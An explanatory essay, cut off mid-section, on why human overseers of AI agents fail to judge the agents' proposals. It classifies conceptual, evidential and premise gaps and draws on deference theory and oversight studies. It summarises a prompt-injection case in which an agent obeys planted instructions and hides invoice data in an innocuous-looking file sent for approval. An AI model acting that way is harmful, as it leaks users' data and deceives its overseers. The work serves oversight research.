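# Conceptual, evidential and premise gaps between an AI agent and its overseer

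## Why an agent that defers must also explain

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, works out a plan and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Few people want such a program to act entirely on its own judgement, so most agents have an *overseer*, a person or group who approves, corrects or stops what the agent proposes to do. *Deference* means leaving a decision to the overseer. A *deference query* is the message in which the agent asks the overseer to decide, including any explanation.

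The value of deferring depends on how well the overseer decides. An overseer who cannot follow the agent's reasons may refuse a sound proposal or approve a harmful one. The overseer may be unable to follow them because the agent uses a concept the overseer lacks (a conceptual gap), has evidence the overseer cannot inspect (an evidential gap) or leaves out a premise (a premise gap).

The most familiar deference queries today are the permission prompts that coding agents show before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with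 a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on most of its plans, and a person now steps in mainly when the check blocks something and the agent finds no safer route.

Those testers could see the danger, so they failed mostly through inattention. The problem is harder to fix when the overseer reads the query carefully and still cannot tell whether to say yes.

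Research on when an agent should ask tends to overlook this problem. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a mistake if the agent acts against the cost of human labour if it hands the decision over. If a mistake costs $500 and a review costs $10, the agent should ask whenever it puts its chance of error above 2%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that one person may have several agents waiting, and calculates how many failed searches for missing information an agent should accept before it asks. Both papers treat the overseer's time as the scarce resource. The calculation in *Act or Escalate?* has no term for an overseer who takes the time and decides wrongly.

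### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

The clearest case of an agent that defers by design is a mathematical one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can, at any step, let a *mentor* choose the action instead. The mentor is an overseer in the sense above, and may be a human or some policy that people already know to be safe. (A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.)

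The agent does not know how the world works, so it keeps a large stock of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow which actions. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. To choose an action it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, say 0.95. It then scores each policy by the reward that policy would earn in the *worst* of those models, and follows the policy with the best worst case:

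$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of retained models, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is policy π's expected discounted future reward if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the three leading models have weights 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. The first two add up to 0.90, which is less than 0.95, so the agent includes the third as well. A bold policy would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three models, and a cautious one 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The bold policy is much better on average, but the pessimistic agent picks the cautious one because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.1.

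An agent like this would never try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. The agent also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one of these at random, according to its weight, together with one world-model, and computes what the mentor would earn if both were true. The agent defers if this figure is higher than its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. In the example, suppose the mentor's figure is 0.7 and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Then the agent defers when the number is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. It also defers whenever every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

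Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent, assuming its hypotheses include the truth about the world and the mentor. In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. And for any event that has never happened before, within a limit on how complex the event is to detect, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it.

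The last result is the surprising one, because nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. The proof uses the hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as it really does until the event happens, and that all reward is zero forever after. Until the event happens, this hypothesis predicts every observation as well as the truth does, so with β high enough it stays in the set of models that the agent consults. Any policy that would trigger the event immediately therefore has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or calls the mentor. However, nobody could run this agent as it stands, because the computation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

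### The mentor as the yardstick

Each of these results is relative to the mentor. The agent ends up at least as good as the mentor, and if an unprecedented event does occur, the mentor probably chose the action that caused it. The results do not depend on whether the mentor understands the situation, so if the mentor chooses badly out of ignorance, the agent is only guaranteed to do at least as well as that.

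A further corollary is that, with β high enough and a similar limit on complexity, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. That is reassuring if the mentor avoids the action because it is dangerous. But if the mentor avoids it because they do not see why it is needed, the agent will almost certainly avoid it too, however good the action is.

Later work strengthens the guarantee but keeps this feature. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that should avoid irreparable harm nearly as well as its mentor does, while asking for help less and less often. An example is a human doctor supervising AI doctors. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), points out a weakness in earlier performance guarantees, including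 Cohen and Hutter's. These compare the agent and mentor from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent can meet them even after ruining its prospects. The follow-up instead starts both from the same state and follows each through the states its own actions lead to. In both papers, the mentor may be less than optimal and answers a query by showing what they would do in the current state, but the agent gives the mentor no information in return.

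In a forum exchange about Cohen and Hutter's result, Hudson, in *All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*, objected that the system is "only safe if the mentor knows what is safe". Michael Cohen, in *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, replied that a mentor who kills everyone doesn't count against the agent, and that the agent will not aim at such an outcome whatever the mentor would do. This seems right as a defence of the agent, but it does not help a mentor who chooses badly only because they don't know what the agent knows.

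Cohen and Hutter define the mentor's policy as a function of the same history that the agent has, so the mentor formally has access to every observation. But this definition also allows a policy that ignores nearly all of the history, such as that of a human who glances at the last few lines of a long log. When the agent queries the mentor, it hands over the choice without sending any message.

This matters less when the mentor chooses the action. A doctor who takes over from a machine can do what they would have done anyway, and may do fine without ever learning why the machine deferred. But most overseers of today's agents have to approve or reject a proposal, so they must judge a course of action they did not think of. A query without an explanation is close to useless to them. In discussing schemes where a mentor watches and intervenes, Cohen and Hutter mention that people may fail to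 recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have happened to take those actions themselves.

### What the overseer sees

There is some direct evidence that the content of the query changes the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user said not to send.

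Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a series of such requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the overseer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
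| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests and refused only slightly more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the last step, which only rearranged it, is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The study was small (20 people per format) and exploratory, but the fall in approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to 24% is large, though volunteers using the best format still approved about a quarter of them.

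In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. They argue that oversight requires four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over it, and intervention in time. Designers tend to provide for intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the other three. A pause button doesn't help an overseer who cannot tell what the agent has done. Passi and Singh also say that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as labour, since the agent decides how to pursue the goal. If so, a record of the agent's actions may not be enough, because the overseer also has to judge the reasons behind them.

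### Inferential distance

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay about conversations between people, is the best-known attempt to measure how much explanation is enough. *Inferential distance* is how much a listener must be given before they can judge a speaker's conclusion for themselves. Yudkowsky argues that scientists find it so hard to explain their work to outsiders because both sides expect this distance to be much smaller than it is.

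Yudkowsky describes a hunter-gatherer who has found a new oasis. The rest of the band already know what an oasis is, why water is good to drink and how to walk, so the finder only needs to tell them where it is, which takes a sentence or two. Yudkowsky argues that in such a world nobody was ever more than about one step of explanation away from anybody else, and that people still expect this, even though modern knowledge can take several steps to explain. If a biologist says that evolution is the simplest explanation of the facts, a physicist will find this persuasive, having learned from the history of physics how much simplicity counts for. Someone who doesn't know that history will find the remark only mildly interesting, because the biologist has gone back one step in the explanation when two or more were needed.

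Yudkowsky's story about hunter-gatherers is speculation, and he offers no experiment to support it. There is better evidence that speakers underestimate the distance. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a review of research on misunderstanding, reports two relevant psychological findings. People overestimate how visible their thoughts are to others, so they explain too little. People who know something also struggle to reason from the position of someone who doesn't. Both findings concern human speakers, and showing that language models make the same mistake would require separate evidence.

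Overseers are also less suspicious than the listeners in Yudkowsky's essay, who decide that anyone making a claim without obvious support is a liar or an idiot. Users of coding agents approve 97% of the prompts they see. If an agent has usually been right, its overseer may approve a query without understanding it, and nobody will notice that the explanation failed.

An agent that tries to allow for the distance would, under the usual definition, count the steps or concepts it must share before the overseer can follow its point. Counting them together treats quite different obstacles as amounts of the same thing. The hunter-gatherers had every concept they needed but lacked one fact, which they could check only by walking to the oasis. The biologist's listener knew every word in "simplest explanation" but had never learned why it should carry weight. The user with the invoices understood both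 the rule and the request, and needed only one more sentence about where the contents of report.csv came from. Each of these might count as a distance of one or two, but the agent would have to know exactly what the overseer is missing to decide whether to teach something, show something or just mention it.

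## How the three gaps are defined and told apart

An agent proposing an action reaches a conclusion *C*, such as "close this valve", from evidence *E* and premises *P*, and states all three using concepts *L*. Evidence is what the agent has observed or recorded. Premises are whatever else the argument relies on, such as rules, background facts and assumptions. The overseer's own evidence, premises and concepts (*E′*, *P′* and *L′*) overlap with the agent's but rarely match them exactly.

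Let $S(L')$ stand for everything that the overseer's concepts can express. The three gaps are then three sets of things that the agent relies on and the overseer lacks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Conceptual gap} &= \{x \in (E \setminus E') \cup (P \setminus P') : x \notin S(L')\}\\
\text{Evidential gap} &= \{e \in E \setminus E' : e \in S(L') \text{ and the overseer cannot inspect } e\}\\
\text{Premise gap} &= \{p \in P \setminus P' : p \in S(L') \text{ and nobody has stated } p\}
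\end{aligned}
$$

Here $E \setminus E'$ is the evidence, and $P \setminus P'$ the premises, that the agent has and the overseer lacks, and $\notin$ means "is not in". The conceptual gap can therefore contain evidence as well as premises.

A gap matters when it stops the overseer from judging *C*. An overseer judges *C* by accepting or rejecting it for reasons that bear on *C* itself, and not only because they trust or distrust the agent.

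### Three nights at a waterworks

Suppose an agent runs a town's water supply. It opens and closes most valves by itself, but it must ask the night operator before closing the river intake, because the town must then rely on its reservoir. One night it asks to close the intake. The operator is experienced, alert and in no hurry. The agent's reason could be any of the following.

*Ammonia.* A probe upstream measures ammonia, which the treatment works can remove only in small amounts. It sends its readings to the agent in a format that no screen in the control room can display. The agent reports that ammonia has risen tenfold in an hour. The operator understands what that would mean but cannot check whether it is true, so this is an evidential gap.

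*The hot bearing.* A bearing on the intake pump is running hot, and both the agent and the operator can see its temperature. The agent wants to close the intake for two hours so that a crew can replace the bearing. The operator would normally leave the repair to the day shift, because a backup main could supply the town if the pump failed. But the backup main is down until Friday. The agent has taken the outage into account but hasn't mentioned it. This is a premise gap, because the operator could confirm the outage on the maintenance board but has no reason to look.

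*The unnamed pattern.* The agent has learned from ten years of records that a certain pattern of flow across forty meters tends to appear a few hours before a main bursts. Closing the intake lowers the pressure in time. Tonight the pattern has appeared again. The operator has all forty readings on screen and the old records on a shelf. But operators sort what they see into leaks, surges, air locks and a few other categories, and this pattern fits none of them. No single reading is unusual, and nobody has ever needed a word for how the readings are related, so the gap is conceptual.

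### Supplying one missing item

To tell the gaps apart, give the overseer one missing item, change nothing else, and see whether they can now judge *C*.

On the ammonia night, either a screen showing the probe's readings or a bottle of river water and a test kit would close the gap. With the hot bearing, one sentence about the backup main would close it, while another week of temperature readings would add nothing. With the unnamed pattern, the operator already has the readings, and further remarks in familiar terms don't help much. Just calling it "pattern 17" wouldn't convey the concept. The operator has to learn the pattern from examples and near misses until they can pick it out of the old records and count for themselves how often a burst followed.

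Unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a gap conceptual. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that experts regularly talk about things their listeners have never considered, for reasons that range from mere inattention to lacking the concept. Someone who knows nothing about South African politics has never wondered whether the Democratic Alliance has a future in Johannesburg. But they know what parties, cities and elections are, so a few sentences would be enough to explain the question. Unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind, can therefore come from an unstated premise as well as from a missing concept.

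A verdict that changes with the missing item is a better sign than approval that the item has closed the gap, because people readily approve prompts they haven't thought about. In a training exercise, the agent could tell the operator once that the backup main is down until Friday, and once that it came back into service this morning. An operator who approves the closure both times is probably not judging it. The item also has to be one that the agent relied on, since other persuasive information might win approval without closing any gap. If the operator lacks two things, supplying only one won't be enough, so a failed test doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

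### Do evidence and premises really differ?

Anyone can state a piece of evidence as a sentence, such as "ammonia has risen tenfold", and use it as a premise. One could therefore object that an evidential gap is just a premise gap involving a doubtful premise.

Telling the overseer a missing fact closes a premise gap, but not an evidential gap, where the overseer also needs evidence that the fact is true. An operator who is told that the backup main is down can confirm it on the maintenance board, so the gap is a premise gap. A contractor in another city who has no access to the board can't tell whether the statement is true, so for the contractor the gap is evidential. The type of gap therefore depends on the overseer as well as the item. This isn't a problem, because the remedy also depends on the overseer. The operator only needs to be told, while the contractor needs a photograph of the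 board.

The contractor's case also shows that the definitions need a small change. They don't cover a premise that the agent states but the overseer cannot check, or a log that the overseer could open but has never heard of. It makes sense to count the premise as part of the evidential gap, since the overseer needs to see some support for it, and the log as part of the premise gap, since the agent only needs to mention it. Every missing item then falls into one of the three gaps. In the conceptual gap, the overseer cannot express the item; in the evidential gap, the overseer can express it but not check it; and in the premise gap, the overseer could check it but has never heard of it.

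The three gaps then cover every kind of missing *item*, but an overseer may be unable to judge for other reasons. They may have every item and still not see that *C* follows, like the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's puzzle, who grants the premises and keeps asking for one more. Giving such an overseer another item doesn't help.

### Disagreement, length, values and distrust

Suppose the operator hears that the backup main is down until Friday and replies that the crew finished the repair this afternoon. The operator has understood the premise and rejected it, so they can judge *C* and have judged against it. Any gap here is the agent's, because its calendar is out of date.

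People can also disagree when neither side is missing anything. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes two friends who study whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. They have the same statistics and reports, and each regards the other as an equally good judge of such questions, but they reach opposite conclusions. Elga argues that each should give the other's assessment as much weight as their own. Otherwise, either friend could come to think they were the better judge just by noting the cases where they disagreed and assuming that the other had made most of the mistakes. An agent that attributed every refusal to a gap would reason in much the same way, taking each one as proof that the operator hadn't understood and never learning from a refusal that it was wrong.

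Length is harder to separate from the conceptual gap. If the agent attaches a 3,000-page log in plain language, the operator lacks only time, and could judge *C* after a week's reading. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, lists excessive length among the reasons people may not understand an accurate explanation. He also observes that any AI system, including a neural network, could in principle be converted into a huge decision tree of only "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

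The same trick would work on the flow pattern. The operator understands each of the forty readings, so somebody could write the pattern out as several thousand conditions on those readings, and strictly speaking the operator's concepts could then express it. In the definition, "cannot express" must therefore mean "cannot express briefly enough to use", and the difference between a missing concept and an overlong argument is one of degree. The difference still matters in practice, because an operator with a week to spare could check that tonight's readings meet every condition but might be no better at recognising the pattern next time.

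Yampolskiy also makes the stronger claim that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, while listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate but of no use to the applicant. He argues more generally that an explanation has to be shorter than the system it explains without losing anything relevant, and that no method can shorten every possible sequence without loss.

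That argument is about whether an explanation can be complete, but an overseer doesn't need a complete explanation. In Yampolskiy's chess example, a program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who follows those moves knows that the sacrifice was right, even without knowing how the program found it. But some decisions, like the one about the loan, have no short line of reasoning that settles them. In those cases an overseer could have all hundred facts, understand each one, and still be unable to judge whether together they support the decision.

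Differing values are another obstacle. The operator may accept everything the agent says about the hot bearing and still refuse to close the intake, because they care more than the agent does about the two hours of weak pressure it would cause in the upper part of the town. If the agent has explained how it weighed the bearing against the water pressure, there is no gap. If it hasn't, its priorities are an unstated premise, and the operator needs to hear them before anyone can tell whether the disagreement comes from differing values or a premise gap.

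Distrust can make one gap look like another. An operator who suspects that the agent is lying will want proof of everything it says, including the sentence about the backup main. If they cannot get that proof, the premise gap becomes an evidential one.

Trust has the opposite effect, since it lets an overseer go ahead without the missing item. Roussos offers a model of how this might work. The listener takes an expert's probability as their own and then adjusts their other beliefs to fit. Say the agent puts a 60% chance on the ammonia reaching the intake by morning. The operator cannot check this but accepts it. From experience, they think the treated water would have a 50% chance of breaking the safety limit if the ammonia arrived, and a 1% chance if it didn't. The overall chance of breaking the limit is then

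$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.304$$

or about 30%. The operator has contributed real knowledge of the treatment works. But they have taken the 60% on trust, so if the agent is wrong about the ammonia, the operator's calculation will not reveal it. Roussos has in mind policymakers who consult scientists, for whom this may be the best available course. It is less satisfactory for an overseer whose job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

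### Better informed or better at judging

Several older distinctions partly overlap with these three gaps. The philosopher Ned Hall, in work that includes *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguishes two reasons for deferring to somebody's opinion. A *database-expert* has more information than you, such as a neighbour who has just walked down a flooded street. An *analyst-expert* is better than you at drawing conclusions from information, and may have less of it, such as a doctor who examines your rash but knows less than you do about when it appeared.

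Elga draws a similar distinction and gives a rule for the case where you trust someone's judgement but know something they don't. Suppose you rely on a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, and you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt the 5%. Your probability should be what the forecaster's would be if they knew about the seeding:

$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

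Here *P* is your probability function, *P′* is the adviser's, *H* is the claim in question (rain), and *X* is your extra information.

When an agent defers to its operator, the operator is the adviser, and *X* is whatever the agent knows and the operator doesn't. By Elga's rule, the agent should care about the verdict the operator *would* give if they had *X*. In the hot bearing case, the operator already has that verdict and could say at once what they would do if the backup main were down. They could also say what they would do if ammonia had risen tenfold. But they have no view about what to do if the unnamed pattern appears, because they have no probabilities for claims about it. The right-hand side of the formula is then undefined. Roussos makes a related complaint that the standard theory of deference requires listeners to have prior opinions on every claim an expert might report, including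 claims they have never thought of.

Hall's distinction therefore groups the evidential and premise gaps, since in both the agent is better informed than the operator. An overseer who has every item but cannot see that *C* follows is on the other side, because they lack the ability to analyse. The conceptual gap doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the operator can see all the readings and is good at interpreting them in the usual terms.

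*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that satisfying a conditional rule of this general kind doesn't make someone worth deferring to. In a version of its counterexample adapted to the waterworks, one of two intakes is dirty, you have no idea which, and an adviser always gives the clean one an 80% probability of being dirty. If you learned the adviser's probabilities, you could find the dirty intake by reversing them, and so could the adviser on learning that those probabilities were their own. Your opinion would then match the adviser's informed opinion, as the rule requires, but the adviser, left to decide alone, would close the clean intake every time.

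Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions rather than your own. This definition suits an agent that hands over decisions, because it concerns the opinions the operator will actually have after reading the query. An operator who doesn't know about the backup main will decide badly, even if they would have decided well had they known about it.

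### Opaque algorithms and divided engineers

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity that keep people from understanding the algorithms that classify them. The first is secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the way machine learning works at scale. Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its inner units do not break the task into parts that would make sense to a person.

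Illiteracy and the opacity of machine learning both resemble the conceptual gap, but illiteracy involves concepts that other people already have and could teach, while the network's categories may be ones that nobody has. Secrecy doesn't match a single gap, since a company can withhold either evidence or premises. Burrell has no separate form for something left out by accident, as with the backup main. She is concerned with whether people can understand how an algorithm reaches its results, whereas an operator can often judge whether to close an intake without knowing anything about how the agent works.

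Paul Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), a paper from research on organisations, describes three kinds of boundary between groups, using the example of engineers from different specialities working on the early design of a vehicle. At a *syntactic* boundary, people share a vocabulary and only need to transfer information. At a *semantic* boundary, they interpret things differently and have to translate. At a *pragmatic* boundary, they have conflicting interests, so one group's solution creates problems for another, and they have to negotiate and change what they know and do.

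The hot bearing is an example of a syntactic boundary, where a message is enough. The unnamed pattern is closest to a semantic boundary, although translation is easier when both sides have a concept and use it differently than when one side lacks it. Pragmatic boundaries correspond to differing values, which the three gaps don't cover. Carlile's scheme has no boundary for the ammonia case. The operator receives and understands the message, and nobody's interests conflict, but the operator still cannot tell whether the message is true.

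*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) names three sources of unequal information between an AI agent and its supervisor, who may be a person or another AI system. Each agent has a limited context window (the text it can work with at one time), and what it has read is private unless the agent passes it on. The agent's behaviour depends on numerical parameters that a supervisor can print out but not easily interpret. The agent may also show its reasoning selectively or not at all.

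These categories describe where the information is, not why the overseer cannot use it, so they don't match the division into evidence, concepts and premises. For example, the ammonia readings and the note about the backup main could be in the same context window, but the operator would need a display to understand the readings and only a sentence to learn what the note says.

An overseer may be unable to judge an agent's request even when the agent is honest. The water agent could be honest on all three nights, and the operator would still be unable to judge at least two of its requests. Rauba and colleagues treat unequal information separately from conflicting goals, and hold that unequal information isn't a problem in itself when the agent reports truthfully and its incentives are fully aligned with the supervisor's. This may be right where the supervisor only has to combine the agents'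 reports, but it doesn't hold for an overseer who has to judge a proposal.

The remedies that Rauba and colleagues draw from economics have the same limit. In their illustration, a mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. By paying a $100 bonus when the miner finds a lot of gold, the owner raises the expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A suitable reward might likewise lead an agent to mention the backup main, but it wouldn't give the operator a screen for the ammonia probe or teach them to recognise the pattern.

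## Concepts the overseer lacks, and whether they can be taught

On the night of the unnamed pattern, the operator already has every meter reading, and more readings wouldn't help. Suppose the operator thinks the slightly odd flows come from either ordinary demand (probability 0.7) or a small leak (0.3). Bayes' rule revises these probabilities by multiplying each one by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If both explanations predict the next set of readings equally well, the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. Those readings may be four times as likely if the agent's pattern is developing, but the operator hasn't assigned the pattern a probability for the rule to revise.

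The operator could add a line for "something else" and give it a small probability. But to update that probability, they would have to estimate how likely tonight's readings are if something else is going on, which is hard to do for a possibility they can't describe.

### A theorem about unawareness

Economists had the same difficulty when they tried to model *unawareness*. Their usual tool is a *state space*, a list of every way the world might be. Each entry is a *state*, and an *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which a water main bursts. A person knows an event has happened if it happens in every state they consider possible.

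Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that a standard state-space model cannot represent a person who is aware of some things and unaware of others. One of their examples is a person who has a house built without ever considering that city regulations might forbid the driveway they want. The example came from the economist Oliver Hart, who had failed to foresee this problem with his own home. Unlike someone who is merely unsure about the regulations, a person who has never thought of the question doesn't know that they don't know the answer.

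Letting people fail to know what they don't know does not fix the model, as Dekel and colleagues show with their own Sherlock Holmes story. In state *a*, a human intruder makes the dog bark. In state *b*, a canine intruder makes the cat howl. In state *c*, there is no intruder and neither animal makes a noise. Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl, but on a silent night he doesn't realize that the silence rules out an intruder, so he still considers all three states possible.

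On that silent night Watson doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he would first have to rule out state *a*. So he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But this is true only in state *c*, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "there is no intruder". Watson is aware of that event, because in every state he knows that he doesn't know that there is no intruder. So in the model, Watson is unaware of human intruders and also aware that he is unaware of them, whereas a person can sensibly suspect that they have overlooked something but can't name what it is.

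The general proof is short. Write $K(E)$ for the set of states in which a person knows that event *E* has happened, $U(E)$ for those in which they are unaware of *E*, $\Omega$ for the set of all states, and ¬ for "not". Dekel and colleagues ask for three things. Someone unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that they don't know it. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event. And someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it. Standard models add that everyone knows whatever is true in every state. Then

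$$U(E)\ \subseteq\ U(U(E))\ \subseteq\ \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))\ =\ \neg K(\Omega)\ =\ \varnothing$$

Suppose somebody is unaware of *E*. Then they are also unaware of their unawareness, so they don't know that they don't know about it. But nobody ever knows about their own unawareness of *E*, so it is true in every state that they don't know about it. The person therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which the standard model forbids. So the model has no states in which anyone is unaware of anything.

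According to Dekel and colleagues, the underlying problem is that the usual way of working with the model assumes a person fully understands the state space, which someone unaware of a possibility cannot do. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) argues, however, that the theorem does not show that standard models cannot represent unawareness, and that these models may be perfectly adequate for two of three notions of awareness. The dispute matters little for an overseer because, whichever model is right, Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation that has no probability to begin with.

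### Richer and poorer vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) fixes the model by replacing its single state space with many. Each space describes the world in one vocabulary, and some vocabularies are richer than others. A *projection* maps each state in a richer space to one in a poorer space by deleting whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

In the waterworks example, suppose the agent's space covers two questions, whether there is a leak and whether the pattern is present, so it has four states. The operator's space covers only the leak, so it has two. The agent's states "no leak, pattern" and "no leak, no pattern" both project to the operator's state "no leak". In a standard model every event is either true or false in every state, but here the operator's state "no leak" belongs neither to the event "the pattern is present" nor to its negation.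 A person is unaware of an event when it is neither true nor false in the states they consider possible. With this change, the three requirements that caused the contradiction can all hold, and people can be unaware of some things while knowing many other things.

Having many spaces also lets us describe what one person understands about another's blind spots. In the main example of Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit but has never thought of an innovation that might raise its value. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each reasons correctly but lacks the concept most important to the other's reasoning. According to well-known theorems in economics, rational people who know they are all rational will not trade purely to speculate. Heifetz and colleagues show that unawareness can lead them to do so.

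An agent at the waterworks could use such a model to see that no message in the operator's vocabulary will separate its two "no leak" states. But the model describes what people are aware of at one moment, not how they move to a richer space. It also treats the driveway and the flow pattern alike, though the homeowner only needs to be told "check the city regulations" and the operator needs lessons.

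The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule for what should happen to a person's probabilities when a new possibility comes into view. Under their *reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios among the old ones stay the same. Suppose the operator has now learned to recognise the pattern and gives it a probability of 0.2. The other two explanations share the remaining 0.8:

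$$0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56 \qquad\qquad 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

Ordinary demand is still 7/3 times as likely as a leak. The readings did not change the operator's estimates before, but now they do, because they are four times as likely under the pattern as under either of the other explanations. The three weights become 0.56, 0.24 and 0.8. Rescaled, these give 0.35 for ordinary demand, 0.15 for a leak and 0.5 for the pattern, which is now the leading explanation.

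The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, which the operator might get by counting similar nights in the old records. Keeping the ratio fixed is also not always sensible. If the operator had been filing early signs of bursts under "small leak" for years, learning about the pattern weakens the support for leaks in particular, and the 0.24 should fall further than the 0.56. So the rule works best as a default for cases where the new concept has no special bearing on the old explanations.

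### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems should explain themselves in terms that already mean something to their users. They think making people learn a machine's internal representations would be a poor way to design our future. One system they describe builds explanations from concepts the user has supplied. If it finds no explanation, a concept may be missing, and the system can ask the user for another. But they accept that with a superhuman system, the user may have no suitable concept to offer. The system would then have to teach the user, and they suggest borrowing methods from intelligent tutoring software.

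The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible future moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many familiar human ideas inside the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas absent from human chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

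The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever explains the difference is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary. For each position, they took the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse lines it had rejected.

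As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which they write as a vector *v*. Multiplying *v* by a position's activations, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find *v*, they solve

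$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z^{+}_{t}$ is the list of activations *t* moves into the preferred line and $z^{-}_{t}$ is the corresponding list for a worse line. The concept must score at least as high all along the preferred line as along the worse ones. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries of *v*, makes most of those entries zero, so that the concept depends on as few parts of the network as possible. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some margin.) For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

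This procedure produces many vectors, but most are useless for teaching because they represent concepts people already have or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

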